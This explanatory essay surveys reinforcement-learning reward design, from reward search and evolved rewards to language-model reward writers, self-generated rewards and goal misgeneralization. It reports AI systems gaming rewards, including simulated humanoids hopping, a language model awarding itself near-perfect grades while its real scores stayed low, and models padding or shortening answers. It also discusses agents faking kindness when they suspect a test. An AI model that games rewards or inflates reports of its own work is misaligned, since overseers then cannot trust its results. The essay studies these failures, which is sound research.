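The agent that never eats earns more under the expert's ratings, but the expert would have to compare whole lives to notice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a tool for making such comparisons in the Hungry-Thirsty task. It shows a practitioner how a domain expert ranks 12 recorded attempts and a coefficient for how well each candidate reward function agrees with that ranking. The study of this tool used the task's own fitness measure in place of a domain expert's preferences.

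Booth and colleagues found that 68% of their experts had overfitted the reward function to their choice of algorithm or settings. To see how common this is, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, changed the learning rate, the discount rate or the algorithm, and trained again. The functions' ranking under one setup was a poor predictor of their ranking under another. Automated search has the same weakness, because it tests every candidate on a particular learner.

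Sorg and colleagues had more success reusing a reward function when they kept the agent and changed the world. One of their worlds had a dark room that confused the agent's sense of location, and another had a fan that blew it off course. In both, the best reward function discouraged the agent from entering places it couldn't predict. In the windy world, the agent averaged 0.078 worms per step with the function tuned for the dark room, 0.081 with the one tuned for that world, and 0.034 with a reward based on worms alone. This fits their explanation that a good reward function compensates for an agent's limits. If so, it should still work when the same agent moves to a similar world, but it may stop working when someone improves the agent.

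### Rewards that evolve without a score

Natural selection works without a fitness score, and some researchers have tried to do the same. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that each inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed the same for life, while the other chose actions and learned to raise that rating. Populations that could both evolve and learn survived better than those that could do only one. Singh and colleagues count this among the earlier work closest to their own, but object that it evolved secondary rewards directly, so creatures were born with something more like a value function than a reward function.

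Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let rewards change from one generation to the next. His simulated animals, called Ents, eat plants, mate, starve and die. Their reward is a weighted sum with terms for food, offspring, pain and four kinds of object or service that they can exchange. One of the four is coins, which are useless, but at the start each coin gives an Ent a reward of 0.3.

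A newborn Ent inherits its mother's weights with small changes. It finds coins slightly more rewarding if its mother has earned more from them than expected for an Ent of her age, and slightly less rewarding if she has earned less. This rule applies whether or not coins are useful. But Ents that spend their time on coins eat less and have fewer offspring, so over the generations most newborns have mothers who collected few coins.

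Bailey tested this by dropping more and more coins into the world. With fixed behaviour, populations always died out once the supply reached 50 coins every ten seconds. In the main experiment, the supply rose from 10 to well over 100.

| What could change | Populations that survived a slow rise | Populations that survived a fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
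| Behaviour and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, reward weights and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Ents that could learn but kept their original reward weights lasted about 50% longer than those that couldn't learn, but they also died out. They became better at collecting coins. Where the weights could change, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03, and surviving Ents mostly ignored coins unless the coins were nearby. When the Ents' bodies could also evolve, the Ents died out if the supply rose quickly. Bailey attributes this to harmful combinations of genes that reduced the population before its rewards had time to adjust.

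In another test he replaced the coins with vitamins, which gave Ents energy and made them more likely to reproduce. Even when the weight for vitamins started close to zero, it climbed to the maximum of 1. The weight for ordinary coins, introduced in the same way, stayed close to zero.

These populations adapted to changes without anyone scoring them, which a fixed reward function didn't allow. But Bailey had chosen the terms of the sum, found workable starting weights by trial and error, and kept the weight for pain fixed. The Ents could learn to want vitamins only because the formula already included a term for them. Bailey acknowledges this limit and suggests that a future system might add new terms when it encounters something surprising, but he doesn't say how.

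### Language models that write reward code

A program can try every combination when a reward function is four numbers. But a robot's reward could combine dozens of measurements in any formula, so the program needs a way to guess which formulas are worth trying. In 2023, Ma and colleagues released Eureka, which uses a language model to write the formulas.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes one round of Eureka on a task where a simulated robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions as Python code, and a standard learning algorithm trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did. Eureka then kept the best policy's reward function and showed the language model how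 each of its components, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model used this record to revise the function.

Later systems vary almost every part of this loop. REvolve and RF-Agent, both from 2025, keep several candidate functions instead of only the best. CARD, also from 2025, saves training time by checking whether a new function ranks old successes above old failures. RDA, from 2026, gives still frames from each attempt to a model that can interpret images, and uses that model's rating of task progress in place of the simulator's score.

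The researchers rebuilt these methods in one program to give each the same amount of training. REvolve performed best overall, but the other methods performed similarly to one another. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback for the language model. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Human designers of driving rewards also adjusted weights by hand.

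Similar systems now rewrite rewards for language models. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing and roleplay, where no program can check the answer. As the model improves, it may start reward hacking, or its answers may become so alike in quality that the scores no longer separate good from bad. A second AI system therefore inspects the answers and scores during training and rewrites the scoring program. The trained model's quality rose 2.1 points on writing and 4.8 on roleplay, and all three judges ranked it first. Li and colleagues conclude that no fixed reward system can stay reliable on open-ended tasks. Two kinds of task are too few to establish that, but the finding agrees with what happened to the Ents.

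### Who supplies the fitness function?

All of these searches depend on something outside the agent to select reward functions. In Hungry-Thirsty, the simulator counts meals. When Eureka trains a robot arm, the simulator checks whether the arm pressed the button. Bailey's world has no explicit score, but he wrote the rules by which Ents starve and reproduce. A critic can fairly object that search only replaces the problem of designing a reward function with that of designing a fitness function, and that the simulator still determines which reward function is selected.

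A fitness function is easier to design than a reward function in one respect, because it only has to score a finished life, not guide the agent at every step, and it can use facts that the agent will never have. For the arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, a search could score each life by the cup's exact coordinates while considering only reward functions that the arm can compute from its camera. Some of these functions would still reward the arm for holding the cup in front of the camera. Arms that learned this trick would score badly on the coordinates, so the search would discard those functions. The selected reward function would not need the coordinates, so the arm could still use it in a real kitchen.

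A search can use privileged state in this way to find a self-generated reward, but only if the simulated camera has the same weaknesses as the real one and the simulated arms are capable enough to expose them. The search also requires a lot of simulation. Testing all 3,240 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty for one lifetime each takes a total of 243 million steps. A physical robot taking one step per second would need almost eight years.

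The objection is much stronger when the simulator has no exact measure of what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small test in which two of the researchers rated recordings of trained policies. For simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the simulator's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another simulator, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

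A search that selects rewards by these measures will keep the ones that produce hopping and crushing. The language model can't correct for this, even with an accurate concept of walking, because the system keeps whichever of the model's reward functions scores highest.

Models that judge from images can partly replace the simulator's score. The researchers built two versions of a new method that were identical except that one ranked rewards by the simulator's score and the other by an image model's rating. The two versions came first and second overall, so the image model was a good substitute on these benchmarks. But the benchmarks rank methods by the simulator's score, which is the measure in doubt. Human ratings of whether a task was done agreed closely with that score for simple arm tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but only weakly for the care robot (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26), partly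 because contact force isn't visible in a video. An image model couldn't see it either, so the search would again depend on a success detector that makes mistakes.

### Selecting for kindness in a sealed world

Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022) proposes searching for good values, which a simulator can't supply directly. Developers would raise humanlike AI agents in a sealed simulation whose inhabitants know nothing about computers or the outside world. They would watch how the agents treat one another and keep the designs that produce the most altruistic agents. Agents that don't suspect a test have no reason to fake kindness, and the seal keeps a cruel agent from hurting anyone outside.

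The fitness function here is the developers' judgement of the behaviour they see, and selfish agents can also behave well. In a small village where everyone meets every day, an agent that cares only about itself still has good reason to help its neighbours. To tell kind agents from selfish ones, the developers would need situations in which helping leaves an agent worse off and nobody in the village will find out whether it helped. They would also have to recognise the difference in behaviour across many simulated lives.

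Byrnes doubts that kindness learned among simulated agents would extend to humans, and Hungry-Thirsty shows why it might not. The thirst penalty wins there because thirst prevents eating in every life the search tries. In a world where thirst was harmless, the same agent would still lose reward for being thirsty and waste time drinking. Similarly, a drive to care for fellow villagers may win in the simulation because villagers are the only others there. Humans look different, live at a different speed and communicate through a screen, so they might not trigger the drive at all. Human social instincts likewise allow people to be devoted to their own group and indifferent to outsiders.

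Developers could make the test harder by filling the simulation with many kinds of creature and keeping only agents that are kind to all of them. This should help, just as testing in varied environments favours reward functions that work in more than one. But the agents still wouldn't have been tested on the people outside the simulation, and the developers couldn't include themselves without revealing the world the simulation is meant to hide.

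Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that even the most sophisticated search method can't help if none of the candidate reward functions is good, and calls such a set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". For example, if Singh and colleagues had considered only reward functions that ignore thirst, they would never have found the winning one. Byrnes thinks theorists first have to identify a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. Human social instincts seem to show that good reward functions exist, since these instincts don't make people ruthless seekers of power. Byrnes accepts that once researchers know the right family, they may need trial and error to set the strength of each drive, which also varies between people.

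## Can an agent learn from scores it gives itself?

The searches for reward functions all relied on something outside the agent, usually a simulator, to choose the best ones. Some researchers have tried having the agent score its own attempts instead. This has worked best when the score depends on something the agent's learning can't change. A student who marks her own spelling test with a dictionary can learn from the marks, because nothing she does changes the dictionary. If she marks it from memory, she will mark her usual misspellings as correct and become more confident in them.

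### Curiosity

A curious agent usually contains a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the agent's reward is the model's prediction error. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, tested such an agent on 18 Atari games without designing a reward function for each game. It did better than earlier methods in many tests. Events stop being rewarding once the model can predict them, so the agent moves on to others. Santana and colleagues describe an experiment in which a curious robot arm explored its own body first and turned to its surroundings more often once it had learned how its body moved.

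Curiosity of this kind fails when something can never be predicted. Suppose a household robot predicts whether one dot on a television screen will be black (0) or white (1), and its reward is the squared error. If the picture follows a pattern, the robot learns the pattern and the reward falls to 0. If the television shows static, the best prediction is 0.5, so the robot receives 0.25 at every step it watches. At γ = 0.99, watching static indefinitely has a return of 25, while going back through a house it has fully explored has a return of 0. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

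Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2017. Their agent learns to work out which action it took by comparing what it saw before and after, and its curiosity reward depends only on the features that help with this. Static on a television across the room doesn't help, so the agent ignores it. The remedy would probably fail if the agent held the remote control, because its own actions would then change the picture unpredictably. In 2019 they trained several prediction models and rewarded the agent for finding situations where the models' predictions differ. All the models eventually predict 0.5 for static, so the reward disappears.

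Even without the noise problem, a curiosity reward doesn't measure whether an outcome is good. A robot that has never dropped a plate can earn reward by dropping one if its models disagree about what will happen. A tidy bedroom is easier to predict than an untidy one, so it offers less reward. Curiosity can still lead to good play in video games, probably because designers make players play well to reach new scenes.

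### Goals the agent sets itself

An agent can explore more deliberately by setting goals and checking whether it has reached them. Researchers call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan et al., 2023) studies one in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a simulated house that the agent experiences only through text. Each goal is a phrase, such as "a substance called sodium chloride". The agent picks a goal, acts, and gives itself a reward of 1 if the exact phrase appears in ScienceWorld's description of the room. If the goal is ice, the agent has to get water and freeze it.

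The agent computes this reward itself, but it can't reword the description, because the simulator generates it from its record of every object. The score therefore depends on the state of the kitchen. A robot in a real kitchen would have to generate its own description from its camera images.

The agent's goals also come partly from outside. After each attempt, a program that the researchers call a "social peer" lists goals that the agent has achieved, perhaps by accident, and the agent adds them to its own list. The peer has to be selective, because if it mentions every detail, the agent's memory fills up with minor goals and the agent makes few interesting discoveries. In this study, the relevant goals led towards two outcomes that the researchers had chosen, freezing and boiling water.

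One valid goal is the phrase "the agent", which is always met. An agent that picked goals to maximise its reward would choose this one every time and learn nothing. Teodorescu and colleagues got better results when the agent practised sequences of goals at which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and then took a few random actions. This method is sensible, but it considers only difficulty, so the agent would treat flooding the kitchen and washing the dishes as equally worth practising if they were equally hard.

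### Learning a caregiver's judgement

People learn many of their standards from other people and keep them when those people are gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a small model of how this could happen. Their agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each move forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward. A simulated caregiver gives the agent 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, but leaves after 6,000 attempts.

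An ordinary agent learns to reach the square, then stops trying once the caregiver has gone. If the square is five moves away, the trip earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 with the caregiver present and −0.225 without. Staying put earns 0, so the agent is right to stop, given the only reward it still receives.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner added a neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction becomes the reward. With this network, the agent continued to reach the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

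The judge also helped with harder grids. The researchers trained agents on grids with one obstacle and tested them on grids with five. Agents that continued learning from the internal judge did better than agents that stopped learning, and not significantly worse than agents that received the caregiver's real rewards in the new grids. The judge's task is easier than the policy's because it only has to recognise that a move reaches the green square, whereas the policy has to plan a route around the obstacles. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for moving a boulder out of a second player's way, and the agent internalized this reward too.

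The internal judge can also be wrong. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the rewards it gave went up after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. The agent had found loops that the judge mistakenly rewarded. Turning carries no penalty, so if the judge gave 0.1 for each turn on a certain spot, the agent could earn 2.0 by spinning for a whole 20-step attempt. The caregiver would give the same amount for five visits to the square.

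The agent's learning couldn't change the judge during this stage, so a fixed judge is not enough. The judge also has to be accurate in the situations the agent seeks out, because an agent that maximises reward will seek out the judge's mistakes. A caregiver who came back occasionally could correct them. The formal model allows this, although in the experiments the caregiver left once and did not return.

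### When the judge is still learning

Some systems train the judge and the policy at the same time. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is unstable. In one of the paper's tasks, a policy moves a small window around a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit. A second network, the judge, tries to identify the digit from what the window has shown. The policy gets more reward when the judge assigns a higher probability to the correct digit.

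At first the judge can't recognize digits, so it may give a low reward even when the window is directly over one. The policy may then learn to move the window elsewhere, which leaves the judge with mostly background to learn from. In an experiment to measure this effect, the policy learned faster and became more accurate when the judge was trained in advance and then kept fixed.

Part of the problem was the formula that turned the judge's probability into a reward. The usual formula takes the logarithm, which exaggerates differences between very small numbers. The logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6 and that of 0.0001 is −9.2, but early in training, estimates that low are mostly noise. The researchers instead used a clipped version of the probability, which made training faster and more stable on all their tasks.

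The judge improves in this example because people have labelled the images with the correct digits. A bad policy can slow the judge's improvement, but it can't change the labels.

### Gemini as the judge

Developers can avoid training a judge from scratch if a large existing model judges well enough. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, with extra training on gameplay. Commercial games seldom let other programs read their exact state, so the team couldn't look up whether the agent had gathered berries or put out a campfire.

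In the team's self-improvement method, one Gemini model sets tasks and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. The team wrote the scoring instructions by comparing the scores they produced with human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter can use the scores to assign more practice on weak skills.

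Gemini doesn't need to play well to be a useful judge, because recognising a finished task, such as a lit campfire, takes less skill than completing it. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in the games used to train SIMA 2.

The team tested the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not been trained on. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of self-improvement, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience. In photorealistic worlds generated by another Google model, Genie 3, the agent practised in cities and often gained 25 points or more on a task. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural landscapes.

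These numbers come from the same kind of judge that supplied the rewards, so they would also have risen if the agent had only learned to look successful to Gemini. In a separate test, people told the agent what to do as it worked through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. The self-improved agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. This test gives better evidence because the game's rules, not Gemini's scores, determine whether a player can build a shelter.

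Training changes the agent but not Gemini, which judges it, so the agent can't make Gemini more lenient. The agent could still learn to exploit Gemini's mistakes, just as a real robot could learn to exploit the mistakes of a success detector. A small set of human preferences from some games may not show how Gemini will misjudge another game.

### Rewarding the most popular answer

A language model can also learn from how often it agrees with itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without showing it the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and each answer that matches the most popular one earns a reward:

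```
answers = [model.answer(question) for i in range(64)]
winner  = most_common(answers)
rewards = [1 if a == winner else 0 for a in answers]
```

This code doesn't contain the correct answer, but the method can work well. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, although the other five models in the main comparison improved on those questions.

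Whether the vote helps on a question depends on which answer the model gives most often at the start. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, the vote will usually choose it, and training will make it more common. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually choose the wrong answer, and training will make that more common.

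He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how this develops. If each round of training ran to its best possible result, the winner's share s of the answers would become

new share = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

where k is a number above 1 that depends on how freely training lets the model change. With k = 2, and with the same answer winning every vote, the shares change like this:

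| Round | Right answer, starting at 60% | Right answer, starting at 40% | Popular wrong answer, starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 28% | 62% |
| 2 | 86% | 17% | 77% |
| 3 | 92% | 10% | 87% |

Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning and each update increases its share, that share approaches 100%. They call this "sharpening" because the model becomes more likely to give the answer it already favored.

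When a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, a small vote may still choose the right one by luck, but a larger vote is less likely to. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among 64 answers will choose the right one about a third of the time, and a vote among 1,000 only about 4% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the error caused by sampling too few answers from the model's own bias. They conclude that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method addresses the sampling error by making more cautious updates when the vote is unreliable. It equalled or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 tests.

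*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, so an answer that wins by 45% to 40% would not be rewarded. But *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority can also reflect a systematic error. If 80% of a model's answers share a misunderstanding, the wrong answer will pass any reasonable threshold.

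### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, doesn't need a vote. It rewards a model for being confident about each word as it writes. The measure, "self-certainty", is 0 when the model considers every possible next word equally likely, and rises as its probabilities become more uneven. With V possible words, whose probabilities are p₁ to p_V, the self-certainty at one point in the answer is

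−[ln(Vp₁) + ln(Vp₂) + … + ln(Vp_V)] / V

The reward for an answer is the average score over all its words. If there were only two possible words, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.61. The score doesn't depend on which word is correct.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with the same model trained on the correct answers.

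| Test | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on its own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting what code will output (CRUXEval-O) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Rewarding a model for its own confidence improved its mathematics almost as much as rewarding it for correct answers, and improved its coding more, although neither version was trained on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement beyond mathematics to rewarding the whole chain of reasoning rather than only the final answer.

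A smaller model improved even more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on primary-school mathematics problems. Before training, it often produced repetitive text, and afterwards it wrote coherent reasoning. It could hardly have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so the training probably helped it use abilities it already had. This is valuable, but such gains can't continue forever.

### Early gains and later collapse

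He and colleagues tested how long the gains last. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with the majority vote as its reward. At first it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers tuned five self-generated rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to the same decline. With the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

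The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred such words give less than 0.00003. The model learned to write answers too brief to be useful. Two rewards that averaged the model's uncertainty over an answer led it to pad its text with repeated words, which are easy to predict. The majority vote and Intuitor's self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

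The researchers could see the collapse because they had the correct answers. If a model trained without them, its only feedback would be the rising reward, and a developer who relied on that reward would miss the collapse.

Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing it much elsewhere. This would explain why the method suits short training on a particular test.

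A more surprising experiment used 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, but its scores on two other mathematics tests improved. A better test score therefore doesn't prove that the self-generated rewards were accurate. Sharpening can help on other problems where the model's most common answer is right, even if every answer it practised was wrong.

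The results on single problems are less encouraging. When the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

The collapse has one practical use, which is to help developers choose a good starting model. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. A developer can therefore compare models by running the unstable training briefly, without needing any correct answers. In the comparison by He and colleagues, this took less than a fifth as much generated text as training every model on correct answers.

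Most of the models in these studies are small, and stronger ones may do better. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally benefited more from the vote. When a model is right more often, fewer wrong answers win the vote, but training still reinforces the ones that do.

### Giving itself full marks

The reward is least tied to the task when a model writes down its own grade. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the reward came from an outside score. In another, the model also graded its own work, but its grade did not affect training. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

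Like a Cart-Pole agent that can write its own reward, a model in the last condition gets the most reward by always grading itself 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing "1" is also much easier to learn than writing a better summary.

One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, learned this quickly. When its own grades were the reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the outside score stayed at about 0.05. With the outside score as the reward, both were about 0.20. The outside score measured how much of a summary's wording matched a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean one summary in five was correct. Matching wording is a rough measure of quality, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

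Overconfidence accounted for only part of the gap. When the grades didn't affect training, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grades were the reward. The inflation was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. A model can also learn a task while inflating its grades, as the other model, Mistral-7B, did while getting 75% of the arithmetic right.

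The training had the same flaw as that of the household robot that learned not to notice spilt milk. It adjusted how the model graded as well as how it answered, so giving itself a high grade made the model more likely to do so again. Africa and Ting recommend keeping self-grades separate from reward, but warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether developers release them.

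### Checks that learning can't change

A language model can generate its own practice material without making the final decision about which answers are correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the majority vote but adds checks with outside tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. If 45% of a model's answers contain the same mistake in a long multiplication, checking them with a calculator will rule them all out, even if they are the most common answer. The proof checkers and code tests that developers use as graders work the same way.

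He and colleagues tried something in between, in which a model checks its own answers to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, one solution is 3 × 7 + 8. Checking a solution is much quicker than finding one, which may take many attempts. Two models trained on their own verdicts did much better than the same models trained to be confident. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the checker, but they recovered and stayed more than 50% accurate, and the number of correct solutions kept rising.

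He and colleagues class this as an external reward, because arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct. That seems too generous, since the reward is still the model's verdict, which can be wrong. The wording of the checking instructions also mattered. One model worked with only one of two versions, while a variant already trained to follow instructions worked with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The experiment shows that a model's own judgement can support learning when checking is much easier than solving, at least for small models on one kind of puzzle. It doesn't show that the verdicts would stay accurate through much longer training, or on a task such as writing summaries, where the model can't check its work with arithmetic.

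## What happens to the reward when an agent moves from simulation to the real world?

A trained robot doesn't need a reward to act. It runs its policy on the latest observation and carries out the action that comes out. Only the learning algorithm uses the reward, to decide how to change the policy. What happens outside the simulator therefore depends on whether the robot is still learning:

```
# Frozen policy
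action = policy(observation)

# Policy that keeps learning
action = policy(observation)
reward = ???                       # the simulator used to fill this in
policy.improve(observation, action, reward)
```

### When the policy is frozen

Developers often freeze a robot's policy after training it in simulation. The remaining problems then come mostly from physics and perception. The real floor may have less grip than the simulated one, the motors may respond a few milliseconds later, and the camera may face low sun that the simulation didn't include.

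The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator picks new values for such quantities at the start of each attempt. An arm learning to put a cup on a shelf might get a light cup and a slippery gripper in one attempt, and a heavy cup and dim light in the next. A policy that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with a real kitchen, which is one more variation. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube this way, with no learning on the real hand.

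If the ranges are too narrow, they leave out the real kitchen, and if they are too wide, no single policy may work across them. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, uses a language model to choose them. The language model first writes a reward function, and the system trains a policy on it. The system then varies the simulated physics to find out where that policy still works, and the language model uses the results to set the ranges. The team trained a simulated robot dog to walk on top of a yoga ball, then ran the policy on a physical robot without further training. A reward function for this task can use the ball's exact position because the physical robot never has to compute the reward.

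The gap between the two worlds can be large even for a simple task. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) measured it in the opposite direction, from reality to simulation. Policies trained on recordings of real robots pushing blocks around a table succeeded in about 62% of attempts on the real table. In simulation, a policy trained on the same kind of recordings started at about 22% and reached 59% after some practice there.

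Once the policy is frozen, the robot no longer needs a reward, but the developers still want to know how often it succeeds, so each attempt has to be judged. For a robot that succeeds about half the time, 20 attempts give an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.7 points takes 5,000 attempts. A simulator can count the successes automatically, but in a real kitchen someone usually has to watch.

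### When the robot keeps learning

Suppose the developers let the arm go on learning in the kitchen. Its old reward function reads `cup.position`, which no longer exists, so a programmer might set the reward to 0 until someone finds a replacement. The arm would then get worse at the task. Say its value function, trained in the simulator, estimates a return of 0.9 when the cup is just above the shelf. The arm sets the cup down perfectly, the attempt ends, and the reward is 0. Because the reward falls short of the estimate, the error is negative (0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9), and the algorithm makes that action less likely next time.

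The value function can still help guide the agent in the kitchen if the designers trained it on camera images, because it contains a good deal of information about what the simulator rewarded. But they trained it only on situations the simulator produced, so it may be wrong about others.

An agent can perform well in training and still pursue the wrong goal when its environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching it earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and ran the agents without further training. The agents still avoided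 obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from reward hacking because the reward function had no loophole and rewarded only getting the coin. But during training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the rewards didn't favor learning one over the other.

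Langosco and colleagues then tested the value function on 950 images from different points in the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In another test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, the value function had learned to rate the wall highly, and neither had learned much about coins.

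These agents had this problem even though their policies were frozen during the tests. The problem gets worse if an agent keeps learning and uses its value function in place of the missing reward. For example, a CoinRun agent would get better at standing next to the wall.

### Coins, walls and a single bit of advice

A success rate alone can hide the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* for 200 million steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's advantage of less than four percentage points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

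More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

A little variety in training isn't always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over a larger region during training, the agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large.

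The designers also have to know which features that always occur together in the simulation need to be separated. In CoinRun, this is easy to see in hindsight, but a simulated kitchen might contain hundreds of such coincidences. For example, if the target shelf is always the only white surface, the arm may learn to put cups on white surfaces, and the designers may not find out until it puts a cup on a white stove in a real kitchen.

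Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the ambiguity automatically, using a method owned by their company, Aligned AI. Their agent first gathered images from 50 new levels without receiving rewards. The method compared these images with the old ones and produced two reward functions that both fitted the training, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps, computing the chosen reward function itself, and got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. A version that maximised the average of the two functions, without asking anyone to choose, got it in 65.42%.

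The paper describes the method as using no new reward information, which is true of the version that scored 65.42%. The better agent used just one bit that the training rewards couldn't supply, the person's choice between two pictures. A result from a single game with a proprietary method is weak evidence of how well this would work for a robot, which might face many candidate reward functions instead of two.

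### How laboratories replace the reward

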